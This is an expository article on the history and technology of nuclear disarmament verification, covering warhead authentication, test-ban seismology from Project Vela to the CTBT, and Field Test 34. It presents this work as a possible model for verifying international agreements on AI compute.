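# Nuclear disarmament verification research as a model for AI verification research

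## What verification research is and what it has to solve

Nuclear disarmament verification research is the study of how states could check an agreement to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons, usually done years before anyone negotiates one. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments, weapons laboratories, universities and nongovernmental organisations have done this research for more than sixty years. They have built radiation detectors and seals, written inspection procedures, and tested the equipment and procedures on mock weapons and sometimes on real ones. People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this work as a precedent. Its value as a precedent depends on what the researchers managed to build and whether any treaty used it.

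Running a verification system is a different job from researching one. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the two governments routinely exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, notified each other of changes, and sent inspectors to bases to check the other side's declarations against what was there. The inspectors had a legal right to enter, an agreed list of things they could look at, and physical objects to examine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material, does similar work. States declare their material and facilities, and inspectors test the declarations by taking measurements, attaching seals and installing cameras.

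Researchers who work ahead of a treaty have none of this, so they have to guess what a future agreement would limit and how much access a military would tolerate. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a group of nuclear and non-nuclear states, is one example. In IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report*, the Polish defence official Marek Sobótka described its purpose as making a set of tools for designing and verifying a future disarmament treaty.

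The two jobs also produce different evidence. A verification system in use has a record of violations it caught or missed, while a prototype has only test results. A detector can pass every laboratory test and still go unused because a general won't allow it near a warhead or because nobody is negotiating a treaty. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, judge the existing systems for identifying warheads "somewhat mature" after decades of work, and add that no treaty has yet used one.

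### What past treaties counted

The first US–Soviet limits on nuclear arms, agreed in 1972, were verified only by national technical means, the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence that each side gathers for itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, introduced on-site inspection. START I, signed in 1991, expanded it with an inspection protocol of 74 pages. All these agreements mainly counted delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the weapons.

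Mayhew and colleagues explain that the negotiators mainly wanted to rule out a surprise attack that would disarm the other side, and a warhead in a storage bunker cannot be used in one. So the treaties dealt with warheads indirectly, through counting rules. Inspectors could check how many warheads were on a missile, but they never had to establish what was inside them.

That approach hardly covers warheads that are in storage or awaiting dismantlement, which make up roughly two-thirds of the total. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, the nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026 and had deployed 4,012 of them on missiles, on submarines and at bomber bases.

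Warheads are also small enough to fit in a van. Satellites can monitor missile silos but are little help in finding something that size, so inspectors would have to enter more buildings and disrupt more work. The tolerable margin of error also shrinks as arsenals do. Mayhew and colleagues compare hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads with hiding a tenth of 100. The 400 hidden warheads would matter less against an opponent with thousands than the 10 would in a world of small arsenals. If every state has promised to hold none, even one or two hidden warheads could matter strategically.

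### Why a warhead is harder to check

A nuclear warhead differs from other objects in having a few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium at its core. Both materials give off neutrons and gamma rays, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away, and the energies of the gamma rays identify the isotopes. If an inspector could measure freely, verification would be fairly straightforward technically. But the layers around the core absorb and scatter the radiation, so the detailed measurements that would best convince an inspector would also reveal the most about how the weapon is built, which its owner needs to keep secret.

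The same layers distort the signal enough that a state might cheat by loading a casing with other radioactive material, presenting it as a warhead, and keeping the real one. Researchers call the task of ruling this out warhead authentication. It means confirming that an object presented as a nuclear warhead is one, without learning its design. The British weapons laboratory AWE concluded that radiation measurements could give quantitative information on plutonium-based, single-stage warheads, but that their accuracy fell as designs became more complex.

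The law also limits what an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons may see. Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping any non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids non-nuclear members from seeking or receiving that help. A British official who showed a Norwegian inspector a detailed radiation spectrum of a warhead could put both governments in breach. The United Kingdom-Norway initiative, in which the two countries jointly researched dismantlement, kept its activities within these obligations.

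At the Vienna Center's workshop, participants from non-nuclear states objected to leaving their states out of verification, although bilateral inspection is easier to manage. Their states had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for a promise of disarmament, and if left out, they would have to take the nuclear powers' compliance on trust.

### A simplified dismantlement

A simplified sequence of six steps makes it easier to see where the difficulties arise (the IPNDV's own model has 14). The host is the party whose warhead or site is being inspected, and the inspector is the party that checks it.

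1. Declare. The host lists the warheads that it will dismantle, with their types and locations. The tool is a data exchange of the kind that the START treaties already used.
2. Authenticate. The inspector confirms that the object in the container is a warhead. This calls for a radiation measurement and for some way of keeping the raw result from the inspector.
3. Seal. The inspector closes the container with a seal that shows tampering and adds a tag that identifies it. Here the chain of custody begins: the seals, tags, cameras and records showing that nobody has altered or swapped the object between checks.
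4. Move. The host transports the container to the dismantlement plant, perhaps keeping the route and the timing secret. On arrival the inspector compares the seal and tag with the records.
5. Take apart. The host's technicians separate the explosives from the nuclear material. An open warhead displays its design, so the inspector cannot watch. Both sides fall back on managed access, which means rules that let inspectors into a sensitive site while shielding what they may not see. Inspectors might search the empty room beforehand, monitor its doors during the work, and search it again afterwards. They also need a second measurement, to confirm that the nuclear material has come out.
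6. Store. The plutonium or uranium goes into a sealed container in a monitored store. The chain of custody has to continue for years, since the host could build a new weapon from the same material.

An error early in the sequence undermines every later step. If a fake gets through the second step, the seals and cameras will record the dismantlement of a fake. AWE pointed out that authentication alone cannot show that a genuine warhead comes from the stockpile under reduction. Evidence of its origin has to come from the wider arms control regime. One way to provide it is to start the chain of custody earlier, at the missile base or bomber depot, where a state would have had to deploy its fakes to pass them off.

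Some proposals rely so heavily on this last idea that they leave out the measurement. Under the Warhead Passport, a scheme from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States, states would declare where their warheads are, and sensors and seals would follow the declared items between designated sites. Cheating would be deterred by the enormous effort of faking a deployment pattern that the other side already partly knows. Mayhew and colleagues see this tracking as a less intrusive first step that nuclear-armed states would accept more readily, but they note that it confirms neither that anyone has dismantled a warhead nor that the container ever held one.

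### Measuring a secret object

Those who do want to measure have two main approaches. The first, attribute measurement, tests whether the object has general properties that the parties have agreed on. They might settle on "more than two kilograms of plutonium" and "plutonium of weapons grade", and the object passes only if every measured value falls within its agreed range. Each range is a compromise, because a narrow one reveals too much about the design to the inspector, while a wide one makes it easier for a fake to pass.

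Template measurement compares the object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector learns only whether the two match. A match is harder to counterfeit than a set of general properties, because a fake has to reproduce the whole radiation pattern of a particular warhead type. But the parties must first establish that the reference object is real, and radiation measurement cannot do that without circular reasoning. The usual suggestion is for the inspector to pick the reference object at random from the declared stockpile. The parties must also store the reference data, which are as secret as the warhead, so that neither side can misuse them.

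Either approach generally needs an information barrier, equipment that takes the sensitive measurement and releases only a simple answer such as pass or fail. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a barrier design from 2000. In it, a "security watchdog" reacts if someone opens the enclosure or otherwise threatens the data. A one-way link, such as an optical fibre, carries the result out to a deliberately simple display and lets nothing back in. A cruder alternative is a detector whose resolution is too poor to record the weapon's design. A newer family of methods, zero-knowledge verification, aims to prove the claim without revealing anything else.

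An information barrier keeps secrets from the inspector but makes it hard for either side to trust the device. Suppose the device is a closed box with a green light and a red light. If the host built it, a hidden switch might turn the light green for any object, and if the inspector built it, a hidden memory chip might store the full spectrum to take home. Building it together removes neither worry, because each side's engineers had a chance to add something. *Measurement for Warhead Authentication* (2017) therefore requires that both parties be able to assure themselves that the host cannot manipulate the result and that the inspector cannot reach the secrets.

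Equipment certification assures the host that a device leaks nothing, and equipment authentication assures the inspector that its readings are true. (The field also uses "authentication" for warheads.) These two goals conflict. To authenticate the device, an inspector would like to take it home after the measurement, open it and examine every component, but the host has every reason never to let it leave the building once it has been exposed to a warhead.

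Some researchers have looked for ways to rely less on this equipment. The US laboratory report *Non-nuclear Component Signatures for Warhead Dismantlement Confirmation* explores whether a warhead's non-nuclear parts could provide the evidence instead, using data that a host could share more freely.

### Where the treaties stand

The United States and Russia currently have no treaty under which to use these tools. New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its end left the two largest arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

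Its verification system had stopped working long before that. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and also halted the data exchanges, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) recounts. Both governments said they still observed the numerical limits. President Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept and wants a new treaty that includes China, which has refused.

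The NPT's five-yearly Review Conference also failed, ending on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet, said a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme was a very important reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Even an agreed document would not have revived US–Russian verification. Negotiators had already deleted a direct call for Washington and Moscow to begin talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

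In October, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, still described a bilateral dialogue on strategic stability as non-existent, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals.

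The lack of new inspection regimes predates the current disputes. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements of all kinds in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s, then none in the 2000s. Their categories seem loose, since they place the talks that produced the 1972 agreements in the era of independent inspection, although those agreements had no inspectors. But the drop after the 1990s is too steep to be explained by loose categories.

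Research has continued regardless. The United Nations General Assembly has begun setting up a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification, and Mayhew and colleagues expect the group to start work in 2027.

### The corresponding problem in AI

An agreement on AI would raise a similar difficulty. AI compute means the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them. A workload is one job on those chips, such as training a model or answering users' requests. Suppose that several states agree to allow certain high-risk training runs only after an independent safety audit. An inspector would then need to know which workloads a data centre's chips had run. The direct way to find out is to read the models, data and code, but these are what the owner most wants to protect. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for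 AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expected chip users to resist inspection for fear of spies and saboteurs. He argued that privacy-preserving inspection methods, which several research groups are now trying to build, would reduce the difficulty to one that states had already managed in nuclear arms control. His evidence comes from treaties that checked nuclear material, delivery vehicles and test explosions. Warhead authentication is more similar to the AI problem, but its tools exist as prototypes and no treaty has used them.

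## Test-ban seismology, from Project Vela to the Joint Verification Experiment

Agreements to limit nuclear testing, by contrast, have depended on seismology, the study of the waves that earthquakes and explosions send through the ground. Much of the early research came out of Project Vela, which the Pentagon started in 1959 after scientists and diplomats had spent a year arguing about a nuclear test ban without agreeing on what a seismograph could show. Proposals for AI verification research often cite the programme.

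### Explosions and earthquakes

Fallout created public pressure for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and by 1957 the superpowers were discussing whether to stop testing. Explosions in the air or the sea are fairly easy to notice because they give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. But on 19 September 1957 the United States fired a 1.7-kiloton device (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT) called RAINIER under the Nevada desert, and all the debris stayed underground. Other countries could detect a test like that only from its seismic waves.

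Earthquakes make the same kinds of wave as explosions. Richards and Zavales (1996) estimate in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a technical history of the early negotiations, that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable in size to RAINIER's. Monitoring therefore requires detecting signals in the background noise, matching signals from the same event across stations, locating the event, and then identifying it. Seismologists in 1958 worked at a few tens of institutions, kept their records on paper, and had one contained nuclear explosion to study.

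The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons programme, first announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected RAINIER. When scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, citing a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the same instrument had picked up numerous other signals of similar size within 24 hours, so even this detection was doubtful.

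The experts relied on "first motion" to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, should first move the ground upward at every distant station. An earthquake should first move it upward at some stations and downward at others, so one clear downward first movement would rule out an explosion. In practice, a weak P-wave often grows gradually out of the noise, and nobody can be sure which way it started. Western delegates also pointed out that anyone could make a station record an upward movement as a downward one by switching a few wires, so they would not depend on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

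In July 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to design a monitoring system. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to listen for atmospheric tests, and thought that existing seismographs would be enough for underground ones. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and expected them to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. That system would still leave some events requiring on-site inspection, 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The delegates did not settle who could order an inspection.

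New data soon made the plan look weaker. In January 1959 the American delegation returned to Geneva with results from HARDTACK II, a series of tests in Nevada the previous autumn, and reported that the system would reach the 90% level only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists had concluded that the number for those two countries was about zero.

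Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to three of Romney's estimates, all of which made a test ban look harder to monitor than it was. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but later counts gave about 7,500. He also underestimated the sensitivity of the proposed network and how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground. He had very little data, though, since only two of the eight underground explosions in the series had produced usable seismic data.

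Meanwhile Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out a way a state might cheat, called decoupling. If it fired a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that sincerely wanted a treaty would spend money inventing ways around it. They later accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

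### The Berkner panel

President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, to find ways of improving the Geneva system without adding staffed control posts. The panel met for two days in January 1959. Its members included Romney, the physicist Hans Bethe, and the seismologists Frank Press and Jack Oliver.

The panel noted that the Geneva system relied mainly on a single phenomenon, the direction of the first P-wave. It reviewed 13 alternatives or additions and picked out four:

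- Unstaffed stations 170 kilometres apart, filling the gaps between the main posts in earthquake regions. Each main post would need 35 of them, at $10,000 to $30,000 apiece for the equipment alone.
- Arrays of 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, which would raise the signal relative to the noise by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.
- Seismometers in holes several thousand feet deep, where the gain might be tenfold if the instruments could work there.
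- Analysis of surface waves, the slow waves that spread over the Earth's surface like ripples on a pond. The panel conservatively estimated that these would identify as earthquakes a quarter of the events equivalent to five kilotons or larger.

The surface-wave proposal was based on a preliminary study at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, which used instruments not designed for the purpose. The proposal turned out to be the important one, but negotiators kept arguing mostly about P-waves for another four years.

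In March the panel considered how a country might hide an underground test. Berkner (1959) reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that the most promising method was to design the shot chamber so that it weakened the distant signal. The panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely than Latter's 300-fold. It also asked for a research programme, set out in the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). Existing university, private and government laboratories would do the work as "a single package", with central direction and funding and a committee of scientists to review it. A central laboratory would develop the monitoring system and field-test parts of it. The programme would also include test explosions, some of them nuclear, because chemical explosives probably could not settle every question.

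The panel recommended about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for explosions. Before 1960, according to Richards and Zavales, American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government appropriated and spent money for seismology at the recommended level, roughly 25 times the earlier amount.

### How ARPA organised Vela

The Defense Department began Project Vela on 2 September 1959 and assigned it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), as the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) recounts. ARPA was a small agency that paid others to do research, and within weeks it had signed an order funding the US Air Force. Vela had three branches: Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Sierra developed ground instruments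 to detect explosions high in the atmosphere and in space, and Vela Hotel put detectors on satellites. The first pair of satellites went up in October 1963.

Vela Uniform's most lasting product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, a set of ordinary instruments that the US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed with Defense Department money. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* describes its purpose as greatly expanding routine observation, with instruments that all responded to ground movement in the same known way. Until then, a seismologist comparing records from two countries usually had to allow for differences between instruments, and institutions did not always share their paper records. The new stations recorded continuously on photographic paper and supplied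 earthquake data to anyone studying the structure of the Earth. Richards and Zavales credit the network with important support for the theory of global tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s.

ARPA also planned seven small arrays inside the United States to detect Soviet tests, built to the Conference of Experts' specification. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles away. American scientists thought at the time that magnitude 4 corresponded to an explosion of about one kiloton, but that they could not reliably identify explosions below about five kilotons.

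The explosions caused more trouble than the instruments. Soviet negotiators objected that the United States might use "seismic" nuclear shots to develop weapons, and the Pentagon did plan to attach weapons-effects experiments to them. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so ARPA carried out the chemical explosions and postponed the nuclear ones until after the 1963 treaty. It finally tested decoupling with a nuclear device in December 1966, when it set off a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi. The cavity reduced the seismic signal about seventyfold. This confirmed the principle, but at a very small yield and in a cavity that had taken a much larger, easily detected explosion to create.

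By 1962 the programme had begun to produce results relevant to the negotiations. Seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and American officials now expected only 10 to 15 of them to remain unidentified. But when the United States fired a three-kiloton device called GNOME in New Mexico in December 1961, analysts using the standard methods calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, when the actual depth was about 350 metres. Based on that calculation, they would have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

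### Eight inspections or three

The argument about seismology gradually became an argument about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting 30% of unidentified events, which it took to mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered three, and for a time in 1962 none, since it regarded inspectors as spies. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy lowered the US request to 8 to 10 inspections a year, and Khrushchev again offered 2 or 3.

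They also discussed placing sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed black boxes, on each other's territory, as three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested at a Pugwash conference. The United States thought seven might be enough, and the Soviet Union would accept three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement on either number.

Seismology could not have shown that eight inspections were enough and three were too few. Research did reduce the number of unexplained events, but how many of the rest a government needs to inspect depends on how much it fears being cheated and how likely it thinks a cheater would be to risk getting caught. Richards and Zavales similarly complain that, throughout the period, governments asked technical experts whether monitoring was good enough, which was a political question.

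Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. At hearings in March 1963, Romney testified that the network then under consideration could detect most explosions down to one kiloton in granite but only down to 20 kilotons in loose soil, and that decoupling might weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban could have found enough support in Congress even if Khrushchev had agreed to an acceptable number of inspections.

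On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that excluded underground tests. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, tried once more in Moscow to negotiate a full ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the delegation, tried to meet his Soviet counterparts and learned that they were all out of town or unavailable. After a few days the Americans gave up on a full ban, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The treaty contained no verification measures and banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory.

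The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty on conditions that included a vigorous underground test programme and better monitoring of Soviet tests, and they got both. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, which gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958.

Seismologists then solved most of the identification problem using surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. They found that, for regional waves of the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from the explosions. Seismologists turned this into a comparison of two magnitudes: mb, measured from body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and Ms, measured from surface waves. An American explosion in the Aleutian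 Islands had an Ms of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later showed that, for events of mb 4.5 or more, they could identify 90% as earthquakes from their depth or location at sea and classify the rest by comparing the two magnitudes.

From this evidence, Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, although the network still needed more stations in and around the Soviet Union. They also think the Geneva system, which was never built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States required. ARPA and other defence agencies supported Richards's research for over three decades, so he was hardly a neutral judge of what the field achieved, but he criticises the government's own expert witnesses. His case against the 1963 estimates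 relies on methods that seismologists proved only later. Kennedy's advisers could not have known how well those methods would work, though they might have stated their uncertainty more plainly.

### How geology could look like cheating

The next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, required seismologists to measure the size of an explosion as well as identify it. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test above 150 kilotons. Both said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The delay postponed the data exchange set out in the original protocol. The two countries were to share geological data and the yields of some past explosions, so that each could calibrate its instruments for the other's test sites, but only once they had ratified the treaty.

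So American analysts had to infer Soviet yields from magnitudes. A magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic wave, adjusted for distance. Its relation to yield depends on the rock around the bomb, which determines how much of the energy becomes seismic waves, and on the rock along the path, which absorbs some of that energy. The upper mantle is hotter under Nevada than under the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, so it absorbs more, and waves from Semipalatinsk arrive stronger.

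Richards and Zavales quote a published formula for each site, where *m* is the body-wave magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

- Nevada, for explosions in wet tuff (a volcanic rock), published in 1981: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Balapan, the area of Semipalatinsk used for the larger Soviet tests, published in 1992: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Suppose that stations around the world record a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.0. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula subtracts 3.92 from 6.0 and divides the result by 0.81 to get 2.57. Ten to the power of 2.57 is about 370, so the explosion appears to have been 370 kilotons, well over twice the limit. With the Balapan formula, the analyst subtracts 4.45 and divides by 0.75 to get 2.07, which gives a legal yield of about 117 kilotons. A Soviet test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would have had a magnitude of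 about 6.08, and the Nevada formula would have given a yield of 467 kilotons.

The same problem had gone unnoticed in the earlier negotiations. In 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 19 or 20 kilotons. Under the later formulas, that magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Balapan, so the Soviet Union was offering to accept a much tighter limit than the United States. A hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those expected from five kilotons under RAINIER conditions. Latter refused to accept the report because it lacked confirming details.

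By the 1980s American analysts knew that the sites differed and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but they disagreed about how large it should be. With the Balapan formula, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, while calling the evidence ambiguous. Many academic seismologists thought the correction in use was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method in a way that lowered its estimates, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

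### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a coaxial cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses sent down it show how much is left at each moment. The larger the yield, the faster the shock wave spreads through a given rock. The method does not depend on the mantle under Kazakhstan, but it requires foreign technicians, drilling and recording equipment beside a nuclear device. It also works only for declared tests, so it can't help find secret ones.

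Soviet negotiators preferred seismic measurements from a distance, calibrated with a few explosions of known yield. Private American and Soviet scientists had set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986. In 1988 the two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion at each country's site, each with a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The first test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 with a Soviet team on site. The second, Shagan, followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September with an American team on site. Each side made its own measurements near the explosions and recorded both at seismic stations on its own territory. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated a yield of 110 to 115 kilotons from distant seismic records, close to the on-site measurements.

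This supported the seismologists who had argued for a larger correction. An American team had also measured the yield of one Soviet explosion directly, so analysts could check their formula against it. The experiment was easier than real verification would be, because there were only two explosions, both governments knew when and where they would happen, and neither was trying to deceive the other.

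The negotiators kept both methods. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June 1990. It allowed either side to take hydrodynamic measurements, such as CORRTEX, at any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to record those tests at three designated seismic stations in the other country. For tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, either side could send inspectors to examine the rock. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it entered into force on 11 December.

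By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October 1990, so American teams never used these rights at a Soviet explosion. The treaty had taken 16 years to enter into force, and its verification rules applied to less than two years of tests before the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

A slower effort had begun in Geneva in 1976, when the multilateral disarmament conference there accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. NATO, Warsaw Pact and neutral governments nominated its members, most of them seismologists. The group was to work out how countries might share seismic data, but not to judge whether the resulting system would be good enough to verify a test ban, so it avoided the question that had done so much damage after 1958. For nearly two decades it worked on data formats, communications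 and station procedures, though for most of that time governments were not negotiating a comprehensive ban.

The group ran three technical tests:

| Test | Dates | Participation | What it tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Exchange of measurements taken from the records, such as arrival times and wave sizes |
| Second | April to June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | Exchange of the recorded waveforms themselves, with four experimental data centres |
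| Third | From January 1995 | About 60 countries, more than 100 stations | Continuous operation, with a single data centre near Washington |

The most important change was the sharing of waveforms in the second test, because every other country could then repeat the analysis instead of relying on the analyst who compiled a list of arrival times. The third test was running when governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) between 1994 and 1996, and it continued afterwards. Its network and prototype data centre became the starting point for the treaty's own system.

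The treaty adopted the group's two-tier design. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously to an International Data Centre, now in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request. The treaty also added stations that detect the sound of explosions in the air and the oceans, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

### A system without a treaty in force

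The monitoring system works, although the treaty behind it is not yet in force. By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). It can take effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

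Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), described the system in an interview with Kommersant (2026), *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are ready, and Russia still runs the 32 on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. The designers aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, and Floyd put the present threshold at 500 tons. He acknowledged that the system will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, although the treaty bans those too.

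The treaty allows on-site inspections in such cases, but only after it enters into force, and the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve each request. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies, and neither country can request an inspection to settle the dispute.

The organisation still practises inspections. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and CTBTO (2025) scheduled the third for Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. About 250 experts were taking part, with 150 tonnes of equipment and a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). One team plays the inspectors and others play the inspected state, which has to cooperate. The organisers planted evidence in the desert but used no nuclear material.

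Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the exercise costs 150 million Namibian dollars and its search covers about 900 square kilometres. The treaty would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed allowing inspections only where seismologists could locate an event to within 200 square kilometres. The calculated position of the GNOME test was so far from the actual site that inspectors searching an area of that size around it would have missed the site.

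## United States warhead verification work, from Field Test 34 to the Trilateral Initiative

Seismologists can study an explosion from another continent, but inspectors have to get close to a warhead to confirm that a country has destroyed it. In 1967 the US government ran a trial to find out how close they needed to get. American officers played foreign inspectors at four weapons plants, where they examined a mix of real and fake nuclear weapons and had to identify the real ones. Classification specialists watched every inspection and noted each secret it exposed.

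### Field Test 34

The trial, called Field Test 34, grew out of a diplomatic offer. The United States had told the United Nations that it would move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Soviet diplomats objected that this was not disarmament. In September 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, proposed that each side obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons in a way the other could observe. Project Cloud Gap took on testing the idea. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up the project in 1963 to see whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP*, a collection of declassified records.

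Field Test 34 used four plants because no single American plant handled every step, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of the other parts. Between 21 June and 20 October 1967, the plants processed 40 real weapons that were due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four identical batches. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, had ten days of training and worked mostly in teams of two or four. They saw the weapons before disassembly and the materials afterwards, but not the disassembly itself.

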